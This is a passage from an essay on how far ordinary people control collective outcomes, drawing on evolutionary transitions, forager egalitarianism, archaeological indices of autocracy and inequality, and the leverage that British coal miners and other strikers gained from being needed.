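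The data are too weak to support the idea, although it fits well with Smith's worry about narrow work. Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction in brain size?*, pointed out that only 23 of the skulls dated from between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago. More than half of the specimens, 578, were from the most recent century. Of these, 165 belonged to Australian hunter-gatherers, whose skulls are poor evidence of how cities or writing affected the brain. Another 307 came from a collection with no information on how the people had lived.

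Villmoare and Grabowski then reanalysed the data, using only modern humans and averaging the skulls within each century. They found no significant change around 3,000 years ago, whether they looked at the past 300,000 years or only the past 30,000. They also found none at that date in the original data when they added a test that the first paper had not reported. They concluded that human brain size had been remarkably stable for 300,000 years. This conclusion is too strong, because averaging left them with few data points, so they could have missed a modest decline.

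Other researchers still think that brains have shrunk. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* puts the decrease at about 10% over the past 10,000 years, and *Why did the human brain size evolve?* also treats a recent decrease as an established finding. Even if they are right, the 3,000-year date is doubtful, and so is the link to shared knowledge that depends on it. Farming and cities appeared at different times in different places, so if they caused the change, brains should have shrunk thousands of years earlier in Mesopotamia than in Australia. Testing this would take far more than 23 skulls. A smaller brain would also not necessarily be less capable, let alone give its owner less say in public affairs.

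### Where the comparison breaks down

The biggest difference between the kitchen fitter and a worker ant is probably that he can have children, and they aren't born specialised for his trade. Selection can't gradually remove abilities that fitters don't need from his descendants, because his daughter may become a farmer and marry a dentist. Some societies have employed people who couldn't have children, such as the eunuchs of China's imperial palaces, but had to recruit each generation of them from ordinary families.

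The fitter mostly lacks knowledge that he never learned, and he could learn some of it. This may be harder for a society, because a skill can be lost once nobody practises it. That loss can be serious, and some people worry that relying on AI will cause more of it, but it happens through culture and doesn't require any change in the brain.

People can also change jobs, emigrate or belong to several groups at once, whereas a liver cell belongs to one body and dies with it. The fitter may be a citizen, a union member and a Methodist, and these groups may expect different things of him.

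The most important difference for collective control is that people can change the rules. Honeybees police one another because of how they are related and can't agree to stop, whereas the villagers of Törbel could have changed their rule about cows. People have also made rules to protect members from the group, such as the right to remain silent in court. As far as anyone knows, insect colonies and bodies have nothing similar.

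McShea wonders whether life in complex societies has made people more like parts of a machine, with simpler and more regular lives than hunter-gatherers. But he calls this unsupported speculation and also suggests the opposite, that people may have kept abilities that daily life no longer demands and used them for science and art.

### A transition through culture or AI

Some researchers think a human transition is under way despite these differences, because culture can take the place of genes. Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood argued in 2025 that culture now solves problems much faster than genetic evolution can. Someone with poor eyesight gets glasses, and a woman who might once have died in childbirth has a caesarean. How well people live then depends less on their genes and more on their society's hospitals, schools and laws. If societies with better institutions thrive and pass those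 institutions on, selection could increasingly act on whole groups.

People depend on these institutions, but dependence isn't enough for a major transition. A body passes on its genes together, whereas countries copy one another's hospitals without copying their religion or courts. Countries also rarely have anything like offspring, and people constantly migrate between them.

Supporters of the idea also disagree about what the new organism would be. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, which introduces a collection of papers on the subject, describes Carmel's proposal that whole societies are gradually becoming crude organisms. In the same collection, Andersson and Czárán propose that the organism is a group of people together with their distinctive culture, and that it emerged more than half a million years ago. Because these proposals date the transition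 so differently, the idea needs a clearer test.

In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) thinks it highly improbable that people will become like ants. He finds it much easier to imagine an evolutionary transition that joins people with AI. He says this would mainly require children to inherit the ways in which people and their AI systems affect each other's survival and reproduction.

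Suppose every child received a device running a copy of the AI on a parent's device, much as the child inherits genes. Some combinations of person and AI might lead to more surviving children than others, perhaps because the AI gave better medical advice. Those combinations would become more common, and selection would begin to act on the person and the AI as a pair. Rainey points out that this arrangement wouldn't have to evolve first, because a cultural practice could impose it.

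Nothing like this practice exists today. People replace their software every few months or years, while a human generation takes decades. A single company may also supply the same model to millions of people, which leaves little variation for selection to act on. If a company or government decided which software to copy, it could change the whole process and might have far more control than the families who lived with its decision.

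In a 2025 paper, Rainey and the ecologist Michael Hochberg asked whether humans and AI could become a new evolutionary individual. Even if they could, the result wouldn't necessarily have one mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, asks what further organisation would make such a combination a single thinker. Without that organisation, the person and the AI might share an evolutionary fate and still have different goals. The person's control would then depend on which of them could prevail, which evolutionary theory alone can't predict.

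## The archaeological and ethnographic record

Chimpanzees and gorillas live in groups with dominant members, and most people in ancient kingdoms lived under dominant rulers. But the nomadic foragers anthropologists have studied rarely let anyone give orders. Teaching notes from SIUE, a university in Illinois, describe hierarchy as following a U-shaped curve from apes to foragers to settled farmers, with foragers at the bottom. The notes summarise the work of the American anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who spent much of his career trying to explain the dip.

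### How foragers restrain would-be leaders

Many anthropologists attribute this equality to circumstances. People who move camp every few weeks can't pile up wealth, for instance, so nobody becomes rich enough to dominate the rest. Boehm (1993), in *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, objected that egalitarian behaviour occurs in a wide variety of environments, and argued that people create it deliberately. Any of them might like to be in charge, but they all dislike being dominated, so they join forces against anyone who tries to dominate them. He called this a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the followers dominate their leaders.

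Foragers' methods for restraining people who might dominate them range from ridicule to execution. In the 1960s the anthropologist Richard Lee bought the fattest ox he could find for a Christmas feast with !Kung foragers in Botswana, and they spent days telling him it was a bag of bones. One man explained that they treated their own best hunters the same way, because a young man who kills a lot of meat may start to think of himself as a chief. Lee also heard about a man who had killed three people. The others ambushed him and shot him with poisoned arrows, and after he died men and women alike stabbed the body with spears, so that they shared the responsibility.

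An adult in such a band therefore has a good deal of power to block decisions, far more than a king's subject has, but not necessarily much power to steer the band. The habits that stop a bully also restrain anyone who wants the band to do something new and can't persuade the others. The woman who wanted a camp near the river could argue for it, but if she had started giving orders, the others would probably have laughed at her.

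P2P Foundation's *Intentional Levelling To Maintain Socio-Political Equality* reproduces a passage in which Boehm explains that he based his interpretation on surviving egalitarian societies, including some that were not foragers. He also applied it to the distant past. *Hail Christopher Boehm* quotes him as writing that people "basically were egalitarian" until 12,000 years ago and that everyone took part in group decisions. He is arguing by analogy, and recent foragers may be a poor guide to the past because many live on land that farmers didn't want, while their ancestors could also camp beside the richest rivers and coasts.

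Foragers in such places were sometimes very unequal. On the north-west coast of North America, people who lived largely on salmon had hereditary nobles and kept slaves. The Calusa of Florida, who fished and grew hardly any crops, had a king. Spanish visitors met him in 1566 in a hall they thought could hold 2,000 people. Because of cases like these, Singh and Glowacki doubt that all early humans lived in small, equal bands. Boehm's claim is mainly about nomads who store little food, so he and his critics may each be right about different foragers. Nobody knows how many people lived each way during the Ice Age.

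### Farming as a path nobody chose

Farming probably changed human life more than any other development before industry. According to *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, people domesticated plants and animals and settled in villages independently in about a dozen regions, after the climate became more stable at the end of the last Ice Age. The population then grew quickly in many of those regions. In south-west Asia, wild cereals took roughly two thousand years of cultivation to become crops that couldn't spread without people. The first farmers could not have known that their descendants would live in cities and pay taxes.

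Those descendants may have been worse off for a long time. Mark Cohen and George Armelagos collected studies of skeletons from many regions in *Paleopathology at the Origins of Agriculture* (1984), and most found more signs of infection and poor nutrition after people took up farming. In 2022 Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues compared the heights of 167 ancient Europeans with the heights predicted from their DNA, and found that early farmers were about 4 centimetres shorter than expected, relative to the foragers before them.

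But more skeletal damage doesn't always indicate worse health. Many diseases take months or years to mark the bones, so a damaged skeleton may belong to someone strong enough to live with an illness, while a weaker person may have died before it left any marks. James Wood and colleagues called this the osteological paradox in 1992. Evidence from height is less open to this objection, and it also points to worse health, at least in Europe.

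The evidence on workload comes mainly from living people. Lee estimated that !Kung adults spent only two or three days a week getting food, but critics pointed out that he hadn't counted cooking and toolmaking, which brought the total to around 40 hours. The Agta of the Philippines allow a fairer comparison, because some still forage while others have taken up farming. Mark Dyble and colleagues reported in 2019 that those who mainly farmed worked about 30 hours a week outside the camp, compared with 20 for those who mainly foraged, and that women lost the most leisure. But Agta farmers grow rice in a country with shops and roads, so their hours may differ a lot from those of the first farmers.

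If farming meant more work and worse health, its spread is puzzling. One explanation is that growing populations had used up the best wild foods and had little choice but to farm. Another is that people first grew crops as a sideline, in places with plenty to eat, perhaps for feasts or as insurance against a bad year. Archaeologists still disagree about which was more common, and the answer may differ between regions.

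Farming could also spread without making anyone better off, because settled women tended to have children closer together. Suppose 1,000 foragers keep their numbers steady, while 1,000 farmers nearby grow by 0.1% a year. Each farming couple then raises an average of about 2.05 children to adulthood instead of 2, a difference nobody would notice. After 3,000 years there are about 20,000 farmers and still 1,000 foragers. By then the farmers can't go back to foraging, because wild food would feed only a fraction of them.

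Ancient DNA suggests that something like this happened in much of Europe, where the first farmers descended mostly from people from Anatolia (now Turkey). In Britain, these farmers largely replaced the foragers about 6,000 years ago. In Anatolia itself, local foragers seem to have taken up farming, so farming also spread by choice. The replacement of foragers is an example of the selection between groups that Dafoe describes, long before railways or states existed.

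In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow dispute the idea that people stumbled into farming and were trapped. They argue that people in south-west Asia grew crops on and off for some 3,000 years without depending on them, and that other people knew about farming and declined it. In Britain, farmers largely gave up cereals after about 3300 BC and lived on their animals and on wild foods such as hazelnuts for well over a thousand years. They may have chosen this, or poor harvests may have forced them. Cereals eventually came back. People could clearly choose what to plant, and those choices could last for centuries, but this doesn't show that anyone chose the long-run outcome of a world where most people farmed.

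The archaeologist Detlef Gronenborn, quoted by the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna, says that early farming societies repeatedly came together and then broke up, often very violently. Farming therefore did not lead steadily to larger societies.

### An index of autocracy

Archaeologists long assumed that when societies grew to thousands or millions of people, their members usually lost any say in how they were governed, with Athens and the Roman Republic as the main exceptions. Feinman, Stasavage and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *The distribution of power and inclusiveness across deep time*. They studied 31 polities around the world, some at more than one date, for a total of 40 cases.

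Most of these societies left no record of how they made decisions, so the team used 27 proxies, or indirect signs, that archaeologists can look for in ruins and texts. The proxies fall under six questions:

- Where did people make the main decisions? A palace counts as autocratic and a council house as democratic.
- Who made them? Monuments to individual rulers count as autocratic, and so does power that passes down a family.
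- What limited the leaders? Signs that several institutions shared power count as democratic.
- How did leaders present themselves? Public art about a dynasty counts as autocratic, and art about everyday life as democratic.
- Could ordinary people gather? A main plaza with less than a square metre per resident counts as autocratic, and one with about ten or more as democratic.
- Could they get information? Writing that only a few people were meant to read counts as autocratic.

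Each proxy scores 1 if it points to autocracy, 0 if it points to democracy, and sometimes 0.5 if it falls in between. The score for a question is the average of its known proxies. If four of a question's five proxies are known and score 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, the question scores 0.625. The autocracy index is the sum of the six question scores, so it ranges from 0 to 6. The first four questions measure how concentrated power was and the last two measure how far people were included, so concentration has twice the weight.

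Feinman and colleagues then compared the index with other features of each society, one at a time. The R² in this table is the share of variation in the index that a straight-line fit to that feature explains.

| Feature | Cases | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Population (on a logarithmic scale) | 40 | 0.112 |
| Levels of hierarchy | 35 | 0.166 |
| Time since farming began in the region | 39 | 0.047 |
| Revenue from outside the local population | 40 | 0.537 |
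| Officials chosen by merit or by ties to the ruler | 31 | 0.533 |
| Spectacular or participatory ritual | 39 | 0.585 |
| Inequality in burials and valuable goods | 40 | 0.367 |
| Inequality in house size | 20 | 0.392 |

Larger polities were slightly more autocratic on average, but population accounted for only about 11% of the variation. Europe was no more democratic than Asia or the Americas. Athens and the Roman Republic scored as fairly democratic, but so did Teotihuacan and Monte Albán in Mexico, Mohenjo-daro in the Indus Valley, and the Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) of North America. The Maya city of Tikal, where rulers held court in throne rooms, was among the more autocratic.

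In an interview in Scientific American's *What archaeology reveals about the rise of all-powerful rulers*, Gary Feinman, the lead author, says that population explained about a quarter of the variation both in this study and in an earlier one on inequality. The 2026 paper's own figure is less than half that.

With only 40 cases, all these figures are rough. By a standard approximation, the R² of 0.112 for population is compatible with a true value from almost zero to about 0.34. For outside revenue, the range is about 0.30 to 0.72. Revenue therefore probably matters more than population, but it may not matter five times as much.

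### Rulers who need their people

Feinman and colleagues use "revenue from outside the local population" to mean income that a ruler can monopolise, such as that from mines, trade routes, war booty, or estates worked by slaves. They contrast it with taxes on local harvests, markets and labour. They argue that a ruler who lives on taxes has to collect a little from each of many people, who can bargain over what they pay, while a ruler with a silver mine has much less reason to bargain. Scientific American quotes Feinman as saying that such a ruler needs to pay only a few people to guard the resource and can more or less ignore everyone else.

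Feinman contrasts Teotihuacan with the Maya cities along the Usumacinta River. Maya lords controlled a valuable trade in jade, cacao and obsidian, and put up monuments to themselves. Teotihuacan probably relied on labour and on taxes from farmers and craft workers. Archaeologists have tunnelled under its three largest pyramids looking for a royal tomb and have not found one. In the premodern world, taxpayers could often move away, so a government that depended on them had to offer something in return, such as water or protection.

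This is the leverage mechanism described in the first section, and political scientists make a similar argument about modern states that depend on oil revenue. Slave estates fit Weber's point that people who are needed have little power if they can't refuse. Feinman counts slaves' work as an outside resource, even when the owner depends heavily on them, because slaves have little or no freedom.

However, the link with revenue is partly built into the measurements. The questions about outside revenue include whether there were royal estates and whether the rulers controlled mines and long-distance trade. A society without a strong ruler will probably score low on both these questions and autocracy, regardless of how revenue affects bargaining. The same problem affects ritual, which has the highest R² in the table, because two of its three questions are whether the ruler was the central figure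 and whether he claimed to be a god.

The direction of causation is also uncertain. Julius Caesar became enormously rich by conquering Gaul and used the money to challenge the Roman Republic, which fits the theory well. But his heir Augustus kept Egypt and its revenues under his own control after he defeated his rivals. In that case, an autocrat acquired outside revenue because he was already powerful. The paper compares variables two at a time, so it can't separate these possibilities or rule out a third factor that causes both autocracy and outside revenue.

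There are other weaknesses:

- The cases depend on which societies the researchers happened to know well, and seven of the 40 are Rome at different dates.
- The researchers scored the cases themselves, after helping to design the index. Two of them checked the scores for consistency, but they all knew what the project was testing.
- The smallest polities had a few thousand people, so the sample contains no foraging bands. If there is a large loss of influence between a band of thirty and a town of three thousand, this study can't detect it.
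- Nobody counted occupations, and neither population nor levels of hierarchy is a reliable substitute for specialisation.

Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that large societies inevitably end up with autocrats. A few well-documented counterexamples would refute that idea, and Athens alone nearly does. But a sample that the researchers chose can't settle how common the alternatives to autocracy were.

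### House sizes

A much larger dataset exists for wealth. In *Assessing grand narratives of economic inequality across time*, Feinman, Quequezana and Green (2025) used measurements of 47,019 houses at 1,176 sites to calculate a Gini coefficient for each site. The coefficient is 0 if all the houses are the same size and close to 1 if one household has nearly all the space.

Inequality tended to be higher in polities with more levels of settlement and government, but the relationship was weak. The R² was 0.16 across all sites, 0.22 for the leading settlements of each polity, and 0.27 for sites with at least 50 measured houses. The relationship between inequality and population was similarly weak. Inequality varied more among large societies than among small ones. The most unequal sites were in large societies, but many large societies stayed fairly equal.

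Farming didn't immediately make societies unequal either. In both south-west Asia and Mesoamerica (roughly Mexico and its southern neighbours), inequality rose most after the first cities appeared, thousands of years after people had domesticated plants. The fall of a state didn't always restore equality. It did in England after the Romans left, but inequality rose in central Mexico after Teotihuacan declined.

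Feinman and colleagues also gave each polity a simple score for how autocratic it was. Adding this score to the number of levels raised the R² from 0.27 to 0.42 at sites with at least 50 houses. Of 29 collectively governed capitals with at least three levels, counting their own, only two, including the Aztec capital Tenochtitlan, were more unequal than the trend for autocratic capitals would predict.

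House sizes are a good measure for comparing distant societies because nearly everyone leaves a house behind, while few people leave written records. But they measure only one kind of wealth. Someone whose house is as big as her neighbour's may still have little say in public affairs, so equal house sizes are only indirect evidence about individual control over collective outcomes.

### Councils and officials

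David Stasavage, an American political scientist who co-wrote the 2026 study, has a related explanation of why some early rulers shared power. In *The Decline and Rise of Democracy* he collects examples of what he calls early democracy from ancient Mesopotamia, precolonial Africa and the Americas before European conquest. According to a Cato Institute review, more than half of a standard sample of 186 societies had local governing councils. The councils were often far from democratic in the modern sense, since many people had no vote or voice in them.

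Ahmed and Stasavage (2020) argue in *Origins of Early Democracy* that councils were more likely where rulers couldn't tell how much their subjects produced. Suppose a king taxes two valleys. In one, all the fields yield about the same, so he can estimate the harvest from a few of them and demand a tenth. In the other, a good field may lie next to a bad one, and only the villagers know which is which. If he overestimates the harvest and taxes too much, they may starve or leave, and if he underestimates it, he loses income. He may do better to let the village elders sit on a council, where they can agree on a fair tax in exchange for a say in how he uses it.

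The king can instead send officials to measure the fields. Once they can do this well, he no longer needs the elders' knowledge, and they lose their leverage although they know as much as before. Ahmed and Stasavage found some support for both parts of the argument. Councils were associated with land whose quality varied over short distances, and bureaucracy seemed to act as a substitute for councils. These are correlations across societies that anthropologists described at different dates, so they don't show that kings dismissed councils after hiring surveyors.

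This is probably the closest the early record comes to the question about specialisation. Land surveyors and tax record-keepers are specialists, and in Ahmed and Stasavage's account they make everyone else's knowledge less valuable to the ruler. Emerson's example of the playmates illustrates the same process. Other trades could have the opposite effect. The wealth of potters and merchants is harder to assess than a field of barley, which may give the ruler a reason to bargain with them.

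This appears to conflict with the 2026 study, in which societies with merit-based officials were less autocratic. The conflict may arise partly because the two papers measure different things. One measures whether a ruler has a bureaucracy, and the other measures whether its members owe their jobs to him. Feinman argues that in ancient China, officials who had passed examinations often restrained the emperor. Stasavage thinks a bureaucracy threatens shared government less if strong councils already exist when it appears. Both suggestions are plausible, but they imply only that officials had considerable control, not that the farmers they governed had any.

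### What made states grow

A state's people or rulers might have chosen its size. In *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) tested rival explanations for the size of a society, its levels of hierarchy, and how specialised its government was, which they judged by 11 features. They used data from Seshat, a databank of historical societies, on 373 societies in 35 regions from 9600 BC to AD 1900.

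They tested which of 17 factors in each century helped predict these outcomes a century later, after allowing for what the society was already like, and tried more than 100,000 combinations. Productive or long-established farming was consistently a predictor, and so was conflict with other societies. The strongest predictor was the spread of iron and cavalry. In their equation for size, the arrival of both together roughly doubles a society's expected size within a century, and the effect continues to build after that.

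Factors such as irrigation, markets and public works added little to the explanation, which counts against the theory that states grew because people needed someone to organise such things. Class conflict within societies wasn't a much better explanation.

Farming was also far from sufficient to produce large states. The most common gap between the spread of farming in a region and its first very large state was about 2,000 years. In 23% of the regions that farmed before 500 BC, no state had reached 100,000 square kilometres by 1500. New weapons led to large states more quickly. Very large empires appeared in the main regions of Europe and Asia three or four centuries after cavalry did, and the chief Kamehameha united the Hawaiian islands soon after he obtained Western guns.

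Turchin and colleagues call these links causal in a limited sense. If cavalry predicts larger states a century later, that may be because cavalry made them possible or because something the databank doesn't record affected both. Turchin and colleagues also acknowledge that the data don't cover the unequal fishing societies of North America's west coast. Other studies provide only a partial check, since *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* finds that six of eight quantitative studies of social complexity in this field draw on the same databank.

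If the result is roughly right, the people of a state had limited influence on how large such states became. They also had little influence on what weapons they would face. *Rise of the war machines*, which uses the same data, found that military technology depended on world population, connections between regions, and advances such as ironworking and horse riding. A state's own population, territory and quality of government made no great difference. A state with an assembly that shared power fairly could still have to respond to mounted attackers from a distant steppe.

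Societies have also sometimes failed to achieve their aims. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* notes that, although people can plan, societies have often shrunk or collapsed because they didn't find institutions that suited new conditions. Increases in complexity have still been more common than decreases.

### Intentions in the ground

Archaeologists can tell a good deal about how people shared power within a polity, but they find it much harder to tell whether anyone steered it over centuries. They may be able to infer from a plaza that thousands of people could gather there, but not what those people wanted their city to be like in two hundred years, so nobody can compare their wishes with what happened.

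According to Scientific American, Monte Albán was governed collectively for more than a thousand years before monuments to hereditary rulers appeared and the city later collapsed. Its people may have deliberately protected their institutions over generations, or the institutions may have lasted because no ruler found a mine or trade route worth monopolising, and the ruins would look much the same either way.

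The Haudenosaunee left better evidence of intention. By their tradition, a man known as the Peacemaker and his ally Hiawatha persuaded five nations to stop killing one another and form a league under a council of 50 chiefs. If this is accurate, two people changed a long-run outcome in the direction they intended, although they needed the agreement of many others. Historians have to be cautious, because the fullest written versions date from centuries after the events, and estimates of when the league began range from the twelfth century to about 1600. The league kept the peace among its members until the American War of Independence. In 1777 its council could not agree which side to support, and its members fought one another.

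## How workers and taxpayers gained power from being needed

Ancient rulers who lived on taxes seem to have shared power more often than rulers with silver mines. Some historians and sociologists think industry later gave ordinary people much more of this kind of leverage. A medieval peasant who stopped work would probably go hungry before his lord did. But when the stokers at a gasworks stopped, a whole city could lose its light within days, because so many people depended on that one job. Governments also came to need ordinary people more, to fight in armies of millions and to pay tax on their wages. In return, the argument goes, these people got higher pay, the vote and the welfare state.

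### Coal, railways and docks in Britain

In the early twentieth century, coal powered nearly all of Britain's trains and factories, and about a million people worked in the mines. Mitchell (2009), in *Carbon democracy*, explains why this gave them political power. Coal came from a few districts and travelled through a few railways, canals and ports, all of which needed many workers, so miners, railwaymen or dockers could cut off a country's energy. Nobody could have cut off the supply when people burned wood from thousands of scattered forests.

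Miners were also good at organising. In the older kind of mine, pairs of men worked their own chambers with hardly any supervision and decided where to cut. Mitchell thinks defending this independence made them militant. In the United States between 1881 and 1905, miners went on strike about three times as often as the average for workers in major industries.

These were the main national disputes in Britain:

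| Year | Who stopped work, or threatened to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1911 | Railwaymen, for two days | The government sent troops, but also set up a royal commission on how the companies handled disputes |
| 1912 | About a million miners, for 37 days | Parliament passed a minimum wage law for the mines |
| 1921 | Miners, after the railway and transport unions backed out of joining them | The miners accepted pay cuts |
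| 1925 | Miners, with railway and transport workers threatening to stop moving coal | The government subsidised miners' wages for nine months |
| 1926 | More than 1.5 million workers for nine days, and miners for about seven months | The miners accepted lower pay and longer hours |

The 1912 law shows how workers could steer policy through their power to block. The miners could not pass a law themselves, but they could cause large economic losses until Parliament passed one. They got only part of what they wanted, because Parliament left the wage rates to local boards.

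The contrast between 1925 and 1926 is harder to explain because the same unions faced the same prime minister, Stanley Baldwin. In 1925 Baldwin gave way. Coal stocks were then so low, according to the socialist writer Harman (1971), that an embargo would have stopped all industry within days. *The British General Strike*, an anarchist pamphlet, quotes Winston Churchill, then chancellor, as later saying that the government had postponed the crisis in the hope of averting it or of "coping effectually with it when the time comes".

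The government used the nine months to prepare. Labour Hub's *The 1926 General Strike* (2026), which also takes the strikers' side, describes how the government built up coal stocks, partly from imports, and divided the country into ten regions, each with a commissioner to keep food and fuel moving. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), which represented the unions jointly, made no comparable plans and hadn't even agreed with the miners on what a strike would be for.

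When the subsidy ended, the owners demanded pay cuts and locked out more than a million miners. The TUC called workers in transport, printing, steel, gas and electricity out on strike from the end of 3 May. The strikers stopped nearly everything they meant to stop. Cliff and Gluckstein, two more socialist writers, report that the largest railway company ran 3.8% of its normal passenger trains on the first day. By the last day it was running 12.2% of them, but only 3% of its goods trains.

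Yet the TUC called off the strike after nine days without winning anything. The National Archives' *The General Strike*, which draws on Cabinet papers, says the unions were short of money because they were supporting striking members. Volunteers drove vehicles and worked in power stations, although many were unfit for heavier work. By 7 May, union leaders were secretly negotiating an end to the strike.

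The outcome of a strike like this depends on whether the country's stocks last longer than the strikers' savings. If the unions can pay their members for three weeks, the government has to settle first when the country has ten days of coal, but the unions have to settle first when it has ten weeks. The miners were as hard to replace in 1926 as in 1925, but the government could wait longer.

The two sides also disagreed about the strike's purpose. The Historical Association's *The British General Strike 1926* quotes Baldwin calling it "a challenge to Parliament", and the TUC replying the next day that it did not challenge the constitution and only wanted a decent living for the miners. The TUC could stop much of the country but did not want to govern it, which left it in a weak position once Baldwin decided that giving way would mean letting unions overrule an elected government. Friedrich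 Engels had made a related argument in 1873. He wrote that workers lacked the resources for a general strike, and that if they ever had them, they would be strong enough to overthrow the state without one.

The miners held out alone until November. In 1927 Parliament banned sympathetic strikes, in which workers stop work to support people in another industry. This took away the tactic that had worked in 1925. But the Labour government elected in 1945 repealed the ban and nationalised the mines, a step a royal commission had rejected in 1926. The miners therefore got some of what they wanted through elections, but only twenty years later.

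### Votes for strikers and soldiers

Some workers went on strike to demand the vote. In April 1893, the Belgian parliament rejected a proposal to let all men vote. The Belgian Labour Party called a general strike, in which coal miners played a large part, and within about a week parliament had given every man over 25 a vote. The electorate grew roughly tenfold. However, richer and better-educated men got two or three votes each, and a second general strike in 1902 failed to change this. Belgian men got equal votes only after the First World War.

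In Finland, then part of the Russian Empire, a general strike in 1905 led to votes for all adults, including women, the following year. Finland was mostly agricultural, so a movement could evidently win the vote through a strike without a large coal industry. But the tsar had just lost a war with Japan and was facing a revolution in Russia, so he might have given in to much weaker pressure.

Rulers also needed soldiers. Swedish reformers campaigned with the slogan "one man, one vote, one rifle", and in 1954 the sociologist Stanislav Andreski argued that societies become more equal when their rulers need a larger share of the population to fight. Britain seems to fit his theory. Before the First World War, about 40% of British men couldn't vote, and once it began, many voters would have lost the right by going away to fight. In 1918 Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, and to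 servicemen from the age of 19. It also barred conscientious objectors from voting for five years.

Parliament also gave the vote to most women over 30, and MPs often cited women's war work as a reason. But many of the women who made shells were in their twenties and had to wait until 1928, which is hard to explain if MPs were rewarding people for being needed. They may have been more worried that women would become a majority of voters if younger women could vote too.

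In *The martial origins of democracy* (2018), Ingesson and colleagues studied conscription and voting rights around the world since the Napoleonic Wars and found that countries with conscription were more likely to extend the vote. Well-known exceptions include Prussia, which conscripted men for a century while giving the rich far more weight in elections, and Switzerland, where women did not get a national vote until 1971. Conscription can also take away men's bargaining power, since they may be imprisoned or shot for refusing to fight.

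Soldiers may have gained money as well as votes. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied 20 countries over two centuries. They found that governments taxed the rich much more heavily when they fought wars with mass armies, while extending the vote by itself made little difference. They argue that people thought the rich should pay more when others were risking their lives. The higher taxes may therefore reflect fairness rather than bargaining power, but the two explanations are hard to tell apart because both predict higher taxes in the same wars.

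### Protest movements since 1900

*Who Revolts?* (Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig, 2019) found that movements dominated by industrial workers or the urban middle classes led to democracy more often than other movements or periods without mass opposition. It used data on which social groups took part in movements against governments around the world from 1900 to 2006, so its evidence goes beyond a few successful strikes. After allowing for other explanations, the result for industrial workers was very robust, while the evidence for the middle classes was mixed. The link was also stronger in urban societies than in rural ones.

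We would expect this if being needed gives people power. A strike by steelworkers or railwaymen hurts a government far more than a protest by people whose work it can do without. But workers may also have wanted democracy more than the leaders of other movements did, or have rebelled more often when a government was already about to fall. *Who Revolt?*, another version of the study, extends the data to 2012, tries to allow for the second possibility, and reaches much the same conclusion.

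Counting protests also misses reforms that rulers make to prevent protests. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* points out that the threat is what matters in this theory, and threats are hard to measure. A government that gives workers the vote before they strike would appear to have acted freely.

The best-known research on protest compares methods instead of social groups. Chenoweth and Stephan (2011), in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, claimed that nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 were more than twice as effective as violent ones. They argued that nonviolent campaigns attract more people, and that large campaigns can disrupt the economy and persuade soldiers and officials to stop obeying. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, updated the figures with 628 campaigns that tried to remove a government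 or win independence. Among the 565 that had ended by 2019, about 51% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. A campaign counted as successful if it achieved its aim within a year of its peak.

The comparison has drawn heavy criticism. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, report that the 2011 book misstated some results in ways that favoured nonviolence, and that reasonable changes to the statistical models make the advantage unreliable. They claim only that the data can't show that nonviolence works much better, not that it backfires. Chenoweth and Stephan published corrections in April 2026, and Chenoweth's *Data Projects* page lists an August reply, "Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong".

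Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, raises the separate problem that researchers may have missed cases because they looked where information was easiest to find. A peaceful movement that the police crush in its first week may leave little trace. But to lower the success rate of nonviolent campaigns from 51% to 26%, researchers would have to have missed about 96 failures for every 100 campaigns they recorded (51/196 ≈ 0.26), and no failed rebellions. Missing cases could therefore explain some of the gap, but are unlikely to explain all of it.

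Even if the gap is real, leverage may not have caused it. Nonviolent movements may choose easier opponents, and many rely on marches rather than on withholding something the government needs. Evidence about strikes is more relevant. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) reports that Chenoweth and other researchers found that strikes and boycotts often weaken a government more than mass demonstrations do. In February 2020, for example, hospital workers in Hong Kong went on strike to demand that the government close the border with mainland China, and it closed all but three crossings.

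According to Chenoweth, the success rate of nonviolent campaigns fell from 65% in the 1990s to under 34% after 2010, although that of violent campaigns fell even further, to 8%. The average share of the population taking part at a nonviolent campaign's peak also fell, from 2.7% in the 1990s to 1.3% since 2010. Chenoweth mainly blames the movements, which can now use social media to fill a square in days but often haven't built the organisation needed for a general strike. Governments may also have become better at dividing their opponents. It's possible that strikes have become harder to organise because fewer people work in large factories and mines, but we can't tell from these figures.

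### From coal to oil

Mitchell thinks that the shift from coal to oil weakened workers' power. Oil comes to the surface under its own pressure, so producing it takes fewer people than mining coal, and they work above ground, where managers can watch them. Pipelines and pumping stations replace railwaymen. Coal rarely crossed oceans, whereas from the 1920s companies exported 60 to 80% of all oil, mostly by sea. If workers at one oilfield went on strike, tankers could collect oil from another. Mitchell compares the coal network to a tree, where everything passes through the trunk, and the oil network to an electrical grid, where the flow can go round a blockage.

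He also argues that this was partly deliberate. After the Second World War, American planners used scarce steel and money from the Marshall Plan, their aid programme for Europe, to help bring Middle Eastern oil to European customers. They did this partly to weaken the coal miners, many of whose unions had communist leaders. But Europe was also short of coal, and cars and lorries couldn't run on it, so Europeans would probably have switched to oil even if the planners hadn't wanted to weaken the miners.

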